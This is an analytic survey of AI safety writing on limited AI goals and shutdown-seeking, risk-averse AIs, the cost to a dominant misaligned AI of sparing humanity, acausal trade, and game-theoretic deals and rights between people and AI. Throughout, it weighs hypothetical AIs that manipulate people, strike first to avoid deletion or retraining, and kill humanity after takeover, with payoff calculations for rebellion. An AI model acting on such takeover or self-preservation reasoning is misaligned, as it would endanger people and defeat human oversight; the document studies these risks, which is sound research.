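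Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that aims to be shut down is unlikely to entrench itself. Once shut down, it can't be uncertain about whether it achieved its goal, as an AI built to make paperclips could be even after making them. They add that an AI can hardly mistakenly believe that it has ceased to exist.

The standard objection to giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which Goldstein and Robinson take from Soares and colleagues, is that the AI would manipulate people into switching it off. It might frighten them, or do so much harm that they had no choice. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make bad behaviour an ineffective way to get shut down. If an AI misbehaves, designers could cut its computing power so far that it keeps running but can do nothing to hasten its shutdown. If they get the incentives wrong, the AI shuts down and they can try again.

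The reply is convincing for an AI that posts disturbing pictures until someone turns it off. It is weaker if the AI's first misbehaviour could be a disaster. The AI's idea of shutdown matters too. Goldstein and Robinson mention that if it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survived. If it expected to be restarted and also had another goal, such as making paperclips, it might set up defences before shutting down.

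It is difficult to make an AI indifferent to shutdown instead. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) returns to the idea of making shutdown an AI's primary goal and discusses when this would be wise.

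### Disliking risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a small, dependable payment to an attempt at takeover. Their example AI values a wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which can approach 1 but never reach it. The first few hundred dollars provide almost all the utility that the AI can ever get.

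Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, and that the AI thinks people are 51% likely to pay what they promise. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

where x is the promised payment. This works out as x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe.

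Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because a much more risk-averse AI would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. But an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the example would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a superintelligent worker.

A risk-averse AI is hard to deter from rebelling when cooperation is the riskier choice. If it thinks its developers will probably replace it, and puts its chance of payment at 45%, no sum will outweigh a 50% chance of successful rebellion. Very powerful AIs raise the same problem. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley calculates that the example AI, with a promised salary worth $800, would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. An AI that strong would take over to secure the last fraction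 of a per cent, as would an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the proposal would remove the "warning shots", failed rebellions that could alert people in time to act. The reply was that a misaligned AI could instead accept payment for revealing its misalignment, which would warn people without the damage. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubted that evidence from such a deal would persuade people as much as an actual takeover attempt. That is probably right, but waiting for an attempt to serve as the warning risks the attempt succeeding.

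Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce this attitude. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open language models to behave as if they were always reading those descriptions. As in Forethought's example, they wanted the models to choose an even chance of $100 or nothing over a sure $37, but to choose a sure $39 over the gamble.

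Two Gemma models took on the character almost completely, while two Qwen models changed much less on the standard test. When the researchers reformatted the questions, the best Qwen versions chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard test. But on Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the target's point of indifference. Because all the stakes were imaginary, the results show that developers can shift a model's stated preferences about risk, but they are much weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI would do with a real chance to take over.

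### Whether such goals would arise and last

Limited goals can arise by accident. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old position had a goal it could satisfy by walking to one spot. Dhoot and colleagues found that training for risk aversion also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Unlimited goals can arise by accident too. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI trained to make a thousand paperclips might learn to make as many as possible, since both goals lead to the same behaviour until the thousandth paperclip.

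Developers will retrain or replace an AI that sits idle, shuts itself down or loses interest after an hour, because it will fail at long projects. So they often have most reason to remove the limits that do most to keep an AI harmless. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes a less worrying possibility, Eric Drexler's model of AI services, in which advanced AI need not be an agent or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction.

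Limits on an AI's goals are more likely to survive training if they don't reduce performance. Thornley compares risk-averse AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but take the risks their employers want because their bonuses reward it. An AI that cares only about its current task could also do well in training. But this limit would weaken as its tasks got bigger. If developers asked it to run a company for ten years, it would have a ten-year goal with many uses for money and influence.

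Limits might also weaken after training. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Alex Mallen argued that AIs with easily satisfied motives could acquire more ambitious ones while carrying out large projects. A single change might be enough if one copy then passed its new goal to others through shared memory. Thornley replied that the form of risk aversion he recommends seems stable, in that an AI with it would not want to change it on reflection. Armstrong and Levinstein are less confident about their own design. Its impact penalty depends on the AI's probability estimates, so an AI that modified how it makes those estimates might weaken the penalty without deciding to drop it.

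## What it would cost a dominant AI to spare humanity

Suppose an AI whose goal has none of these limits has already taken over. It can always use more resources, and people can no longer stop or punish it. Whether they live then depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them and on how much it cares about them, if at all.

### Why complete indifference kills

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about humans at all and could burn living things for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of the biosphere (everything alive on Earth) holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An indifferent AI gains by collecting forests and people as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. People often object that the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy,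 but the AI can harvest those as well.

A dominant AI could also kill everyone indirectly by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would capture nearly all of the Sun's light, and the Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them closely enough to catch every attempt, or to protect all its machinery from whatever they built next.

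These arguments show that an indifferent AI would gain something from people's deaths, but not how much. By Soares's figure, the biosphere holds about as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in less than half a millisecond. As fuel, the biosphere is worth almost nothing to an AI that can harvest energy from stars, though it may be worth a good deal to one that is still confined to the Earth and needs energy quickly.

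### A hole in the Dyson sphere

Yudkowsky made a similar calculation for sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that he co-founded.) He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. If R is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres, the Earth catches this share of the Sun's light:

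πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for that light would give up the same fraction of the Sun's energy, which is like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune.

Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send someone $77 merely because he can afford it. He could buy a $77 biscuit, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far more than his fortune would. Spending at random wouldn't make the gift much more likely either, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases of $77, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

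The resources actually needed to leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight depend on how the AI makes it. Collectors near the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so they keep crossing the line between the Sun and the Earth. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that a gap that follows the Earth is physically possible but would take effort, and that the AI would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the Earth.

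A simpler design would leave a permanent gap everywhere that the line from the Sun to the Earth passes in the course of a year. This gap is a thin ring that takes up R ÷ d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. It is nearly 100,000 times as large as the moving hole, and on Arnault's scale it raises the bill from $77 to about $7 million. (Both figures treat the Sun as a point. Because the Sun is wide, collectors close to it would have to leave a larger gap, though a second layer further out could catch the light that missed the Earth.)

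An AI could keep people alive with less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, although growing their food would take more. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent. The energy needed can therefore vary by a factor of about 20 billion, depending on whether the AI leaves the sky open or feeds people in a sealed habitat. Even the smallest amount is above zero, which is all Yudkowsky's argument requires if the AI gets nothing in return.

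His argument also assumes that some AI would want all of the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider that AI a failure and build another. One ambitious AI would be enough to enclose the Sun, even if many modest ones left it alone.

### The cost of waiting

Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He thought very little of this would come from burning the biosphere, and that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth were more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would make the Earth unlivable long before it enclosed the Sun. To keep the Earth livable, it would have to slow down, and Christiano guessed the delay would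 be closer to a month than a year.

If a dominant AI set out for other galaxies a month later, it would reach fewer of them, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. But it would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies it could otherwise have reached.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives similar figures. Greenblatt expects that sparing people would probably delay the AI by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth as it is would take the most resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Keeping only uploads, digital copies of people's brains run on computers, might take about a trillionth.

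The discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how an AI could spare humanity with only a short delay. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. Giving those people a star a few decades later would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's total resources. Leaving the Sun alone for ever is therefore a significant loss only to an AI that is confined to one solar system. An AI that intends to spread across galaxies would lose much more by waiting a month.

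Christiano also thinks that Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence applies mainly to weak AIs. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from people far below one in a billion. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman pointed out that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human would still take only a tiny share of its resources.

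### How much the AI has to care

The formula used earlier for an agent that values both paperclips and human welfare, U = P + c × W, can express this dispute. Let P be the paperclips the AI makes, as a share of the most it could make. Let W be 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't, and let k be the share of its paperclips that the AI loses by sparing them. Its utility is then

1 − k + c if it spares people, and
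1 if it doesn't.

It spares them if c is greater than k. The table shows what happens at the two ends of Christiano's range.

| Weight on people's survival (c) | Sparing costs a trillionth | Sparing costs a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | People die | People die |
| One in ten billion | People live | People die |
| One in a million | People live | People live |
| Minus one in a million | People die | People die |

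Soares is right about the top row. An AI that gives people no weight would let them die to save a trillionth of its resources, or even much less. But an AI that gives them a weight of one in a million values their survival a thousand times more than the resources it would give up to spare them, even at the higher of the two figures.

An AI that gives human survival a weight of minus one in a million would kill people even if sparing them required no resources. It would give up as much as a millionth of its resources to kill them, while an indifferent AI would gain at most a billionth by doing so. Christiano therefore concludes that even tiny preferences for or against human survival will outweigh what the AI gains by taking people's resources, and that the debate should be about those preferences.

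Several things could make k much larger than a billionth. For example, if leaving people alive gives them one chance in 100,000 of ruining all the AI's plans, then k is at least one in 100,000, and a weight of one in a million on their survival no longer protects them.

An impatient AI would lose even more by sparing humanity. If it counts each year's results as worth 90% of the previous year's, it loses about 0.9% of everything it values from a month's delay, so it would spare people only if it gave them a weight of nearly 1%. Greenblatt replies that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a long struggle for power and more reason to accept a deal.

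A race between AIs could have a similar effect. An AI that slowed down alone might lose most of its share to the others, even though each would lose very little if they all slowed down together. Greenblatt adds that an AI may never get round to sparing humanity. People and organisations are very bad at carrying out priorities that are tiny and unrelated to the rest of their work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to do so.

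### A small weight or a small share of the budget

The word "slight" is ambiguous, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cares slightly about people need not give them a slight share of what it has. Even if preserving the Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the reachable universe, that might be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

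Another reader's example, meant to illustrate an AI that would spare people, shows how serious this is. The AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and values what it can do with a star at 1,000, so it would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But if the delay would lose it a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it lets them die. With a billion galaxies to gain, its weight on human survival is only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low for it to spare humanity even in the table's case with the smallest loss.

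Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people however rich it became. He argued that humans often behave like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Other readers thought this was a human quirk and a poor guide to what reinforcement learning would produce, or even that it would handicap a superintelligence.

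The answer also depends on how much the AI's main goal gains from additional resources. An AI that would be almost satisfied with half the universe gains little from the last galaxy, so a small absolute concern for people can outweigh that gain. An AI that adds up paperclips values the last galaxy as much as the first. The argument that sparing humanity would take only a billionth of the AI's resources is therefore reassuring for some goals but nearly irrelevant for others.

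### Whether an AI would care slightly

Soares believes that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that would last as the AI became far more capable and reflected on what it wanted.

Christiano finds this much too confident. He expects preferences to form messily, and sees many ways an AI might come to care a little, for good or ill, about the civilisation that created it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he observes that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a bit about people, but not one as low as 10%.

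Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the comparison with humans in another part of their supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences as freely as people do. Even if an AI did, and "free people getting what they want" was among its billions of small preferences, they expect its other preferences to distort that one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly change some things about them.

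The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, to show that few of the ways an AI could care about people would be the right ones.

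A large enough c in the formula doesn't help if the AI's W measures something other than what people would call welfare. This is a strong objection to expecting a good future from slight caring, but a weaker argument for extinction, because people remain alive in several of these unpleasant futures, and it's easier for an AI to keep people alive than to make their lives go well. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing us.

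The comparison with Arnault's random purchases also has a limit, because developers train AI systems on human writing and try to make them helpful to people. This makes preferences about people far likelier than preferences about, say, piles of forty-one stones (an example from the supplement of something cheap that hardly anyone keeps at home). But such preferences won't all favour human survival. As the reader who raised the example of the peaches pointed out, an AI that acts on small motives might act on a small wish to make the Earth beautiful or law-abiding, and kill everyone in the process.

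### Payment from distant civilisations

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else made it worthwhile. Aliens it met much later might reward it for keeping humanity alive, or might buy stored records of human brains. Soares considers the sale of brain records plausible, although it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether an AI would let them live.

In acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. David Matolcsi proposes such a trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A civilisation like ours that succeeds in aligning its AI and spreads across the universe could run realistic simulations of AIs that have just taken over a planet, and give ten real planets to each one that spares its people. An AI that takes over our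 world won't know whether it is in such a simulation.

Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people gains the AI ten planets if it's in a simulation and costs it one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. So an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare them if

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The calculation leaves out delay. If the AI loses a galaxy by waiting a month, ten planets won't make up for it, and the civilisation would have to offer galaxies instead. A civilisation that owned a billion galaxies might still be able to do this.

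Soares made three objections to ideas of this kind, chiefly that humanity's failure may be close to inevitable. He reasons from the many-worlds view of quantum physics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If success were 75 coin tosses away, the branches where humanity fails would outnumber those where it succeeds by 2⁷⁵ to one, or about 4 × 10²². The survivors would then struggle to secure a single star for the losers, even if they traded away everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are far better than that. He also argues that the branching point could be set 200 years ago instead of today, which leaves more room for some branches to succeed.

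Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what each unknown AI would want as payment. Matolcsi answers that they could find out by watching the simulated AI. Lastly, Soares suspected that the survivors would rather spend their wealth on something else. Matolcsi answers that a few individuals could pay from their own share, and says he would do so himself.

A further difficulty, raised in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that buyers might want different things. Some might offer more for a perfectly preserved copy of humanity in storage than for people who had gone on living and changing for millions of years, and an AI that hoped to please the widest range of buyers might put everyone in storage. Before it is clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, Matolcsi's AI also has to commit to never harming people, and it might prefer to wait and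 see. The proposal gives some goal-driven AIs a reason to hesitate, but whether it works depends on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about parties that it may never observe.

### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

Greenblatt's essay combines these considerations into an estimate of deaths if an AI takes over. He defines extinction as the death of every human being within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts someone as dead if the AI drastically changes them without their informed consent, but not if it uploads them with their agreement.

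He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, at about 85%. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or irrationality. Together these give

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70%, that people survive the expansion. The figure rises a little because the AI might care a lot about people (he gives a 30% chance of a weight above one in a thousand) and a little more because it might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes.

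| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Raise the expected toll from this cause to about 30% of people |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Raise the expected toll from this cause to about 25% of people |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The total is

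25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone now alive. Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but the table roughly reproduces it. If extinction doesn't happen, the expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and an AI that wants people dead perhaps 3%. Treating these as independent leaves 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, alive.

The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die. The survivors' lives would not be near-neutral in the sense used here, because they would have lost control of their future in every case and might be living in shelters on a ruined planet.

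Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his figures have changed over time. In the discussion beneath Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. If a takeover did kill that many, he put the chance that it would kill everyone at two-thirds, which makes extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. He later cut the chance of more than 99% dying to 20%. After publishing the 2025 estimate, he left extinction at about 25% but raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%.

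His later comments also show how much depends on trade. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one part in ten billion on people at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it a sufficient reason at about 75%, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

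which is almost exactly his original 85%. Without trade, only the 35% is left. Allow a 15% chance that the motive isn't enough, and people survive the expansion about 30% of the time instead of about 70%. Anyone who thinks that an AI won't bargain with distant civilisations should therefore expect far more deaths than Greenblatt does, even if they accept the rest of his reasoning.

### Estimates closer to certain death

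One of Greenblatt's readers accepted his framework but gave the AI only a 10–15% chance of caring even a little. The reader attributed about 1% to preferences acquired in training, 1% to trade with human survivors in other branches, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. On these estimates, there is at least an 85% chance that industrial expansion would kill most or all of humanity.

Another critic puts expected deaths, given takeover, at about 89%. This forecast gives a 29% chance that people go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of them, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If takeover happens only in the first two cases, and the middle one kills half of humanity on average, then

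(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89

The critic's main reason is that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also hold off disaster until they fail, and deaths then rise very quickly. Similarly, few fatal airliner crashes kill about half of the people on board.

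This argument is good when the outcome of the struggle is still open, but less convincing when an AI already holds effectively all power, because resistance that can't succeed gives the AI little reason to kill anyone. Greenblatt points out that coup leaders usually kill only a small part of the population. Other readers replied that human rulers need subjects, or at least customers, while an AI might need neither.

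Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, as their book's title states. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, they write that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". Greenblatt also thinks that everyone would die if the AI had no motive of any kind to keep them alive. His estimate is 25% rather than near-certainty mostly because he gives an 85% chance that the AI would have such a motive, a chance they would put close to zero.

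Greenblatt doubts that the difference should change what people do, since preventing a takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would be worth nearly as much effort as preventing one that killed nine-tenths. Soares told Christiano that he couldn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

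## Trade, avoidance and displacement between people and misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that hasn't taken over has to deal with people who can still help or hurt it. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Brennan-Marquez argues that such an AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. He bases this on how species and rival human groups usually treat each other.

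### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some of his examples are mutualisms, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could probably wipe out bees, but protect them because bees pollinate crops.

In other cases, fighting isn't worth the trouble. Swimmers move away from jellyfish. Criminal gangs look for new markets more often than they try to destroy each other, because the victims of an attack adapt and hit back. Brennan-Marquez thinks indifference is the most common pattern. People ignore plankton, and an AI that wanted only to master the game of Go might likewise ignore people.

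He grants that human indifference has ruined many rainforest species, but says such cases are a small share of relationships between species. That share is misleading because it counts a vast number of ocean species that never compete with people. An AI would need land, electricity and minerals that people already use, so a closer comparison is with animals that lived where people wanted to farm.

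The comparisons also differ in how unequal the two sides are. Wolves and geladas are fairly evenly matched, as rival gangs often are, and fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between them. People are far more powerful than bees or jellyfish, but bees are protected because nobody has a cheap substitute for pollination, and jellyfish because hardly anyone wants their patch of sea. None of the peaceful cases involves a far stronger party that wants what the weaker one has, doesn't need its help and leaves it alone anyway.

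Brennan-Marquez replies that greater capability gives no reason to expect worse odds, since advances that make people easier to destroy also make them easier to avoid. But avoiding people also means leaving them what they have. Suppose an AI would use 10 units of resources to destroy a rival and 2 to keep out of its way, and the rival occupies land worth 3 units to the AI. Avoidance uses 2 units and forgoes 3, for a total of 5, so the AI leaves the rival alone. If better technology cuts the resources needed for each option to a tenth, destruction takes 1 unit, while avoidance takes 0.2 and still forgoes land worth 3, so the AI attacks. The AI would leave the rival alone only if the technology also gave it so much land or energy elsewhere that it stopped wanting the rival's.

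In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power for a similar reason. The stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens, so strategic models don't apply when the gap is extreme, as when people step on anthills.

Some very unequal partnerships last. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that this is because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, survive inside their hosts, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion when it acquired another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done.

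Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might in some sense farm people but doubts that this would be a catastrophe, because domestication has spared Bengal cats the constant search for food. Domesticated people might be comfortable, but they would still be disempowered.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

People might seem to have nothing to offer an AI that can do every job better. The theory of comparative advantage shows why trade could still pay. Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour designing chips or repairing computers:

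| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

Suppose a person can make one design or two repairs in an hour, and the AI is 100 times better at designing but only 10 times better at repairing. The AI could make five designs in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could make only half a design in the time she takes. Both therefore gain if the AI trades more than half a design but fewer than five for each repair. If they agree on two, the person can do two repairs in an hour and receive four designs, instead of the one she could have made herself. The AI gives up four designs, instead of the ten it could have made in the time it would have spent on those repairs.

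Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this reasoning to a misaligned AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Computing time it spends piloting maintenance robots is time it can't spend on primes. It might therefore hire people to look after its servers and give them something it can produce easily in return, such as the formula for a vaccine.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. If millions of people offered repairs to a single AI, they would bid the price of a repair down towards half a design, which would leave them hardly better off than without trade. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise the price, but never above five designs.

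### When a person's keep costs more than her work

The theory compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other party's land. In the example, the AI could do the person's two repairs itself in six minutes, so an hour of her work is worth six minutes of its running time. If the land and energy that support her for each hour she works (including her share of sleep and days off) could run the AI for 12 minutes, the AI would get twice as much from those resources as from her work. If she rents her land, the AI could get it without attacking her, by outbidding her for it.

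Suppose the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs. It still gives up five designs for each repair, so the person's comparative advantage is unchanged. But the AI can now do her hour's work in 36 seconds. Unless it also needs more energy to run, she has to live on a tenth as much as before to be worth keeping.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and write that an AI short of energy would have strong incentives to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". But they think computer chips might be the scarcer resource, and people don't need advanced chips to stay alive. An AI with plenty of electricity and few chips could be willing to feed people who saved it computing time. A cleverer AI might also make energy abundant, for example by inventing working fusion reactors.

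This requires chips to stay scarce even when energy is plentiful. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein build on, makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into computing. Mohseni reports that Smith accepts it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Factories turn energy and minerals into chips, so a shortage that protects people would have to come from something slower to expand.

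The AI might also replace the person with a better partner. Even if her work is worth more than the land and energy needed to support her, a repair robot using the same resources might do three times as much work.

### Ants and horses

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often say "We don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) takes them to mean that ants have nothing people couldn't take or do better themselves, an explanation she considers "broadly wrong". As Brennan-Marquez summarises her example, the obstacle is that people and ants can't communicate. If they could, people might trade with ants for work in dangerous narrow spaces or for discreet surveillance. People and AIs can already talk, so they don't face that obstacle.

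People and a misaligned AI can make a deal if they can communicate, but the AI will only accept if it prefers the deal to its alternatives. A homeowner who finds ants in the kitchen would probably put down poison even if the ants could offer to inspect the pipes.

Soares has compared people's position to that of horses. Horses understand people well enough to pull a plough, and for centuries their work was worth their feed. Mohseni notes that the United States then lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had nothing against horses, but machines served them better, and the land that grew hay could grow something else.

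Unlike horses, people own the land, run the courts and can sabotage machines, which could protect them. Whether it does depends on what an AI could gain by attacking them.

### Rights that could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages such an attack. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, and has a strong incentive to do so if the AI's goals differ from its own. A strategic AI would expect this and try to act first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down.

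Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Shutting the AI down or changing its goals counts as an attack by people. If the other side attacks, attacking gives a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side doesn't, attacking gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the result requires that striking first brings an advantage and that war destroys a lot.

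A law against deleting AIs might not be enough. In one version of the model, people still make a protected AI work for them, which gives it a payoff of 1,500 and them 3,500. That arrangement is stable, since the AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would still need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so no division could satisfy both.

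Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then earn computing power for its own goal by doing useful work, and a court could enforce each deal. Courts could not enforce an agreement not to overthrow humanity, because they might no longer exist if the AI broke it. But a long series of small trades could be worth more to the AI than overthrowing humanity. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to the AI, slightly more than a successful attack.

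Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade also reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither group could make the other economically useless within a few years.

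In the new game, each side does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks, so each needs to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, trading is the better choice only when the other side is at least 99.9% likely to trade. If it's worth 10,000, a probability above 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights before they become dangerous would signal that people intend to cooperate.

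Their model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, whatever it earned earlier. A real AI could trade 1,667 times, keep its earnings and then attack, so the remaining trades must always be worth more than what it would gain by attacking. If the AI discounts the future only slightly, more trades can generally make up for it, as Salib and Goldstein say. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so each trade would have to be worth much more.

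### Agreements with a rising power

The main objection is that an agreement may not survive a large shift in power. Goldstein examines this problem with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division is always better for both than fighting. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from a war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%.

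This reasoning can fail when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining resources and give the rest to the winner. People have a 70% chance of winning now, but their chance will fall to 10% after the first year.

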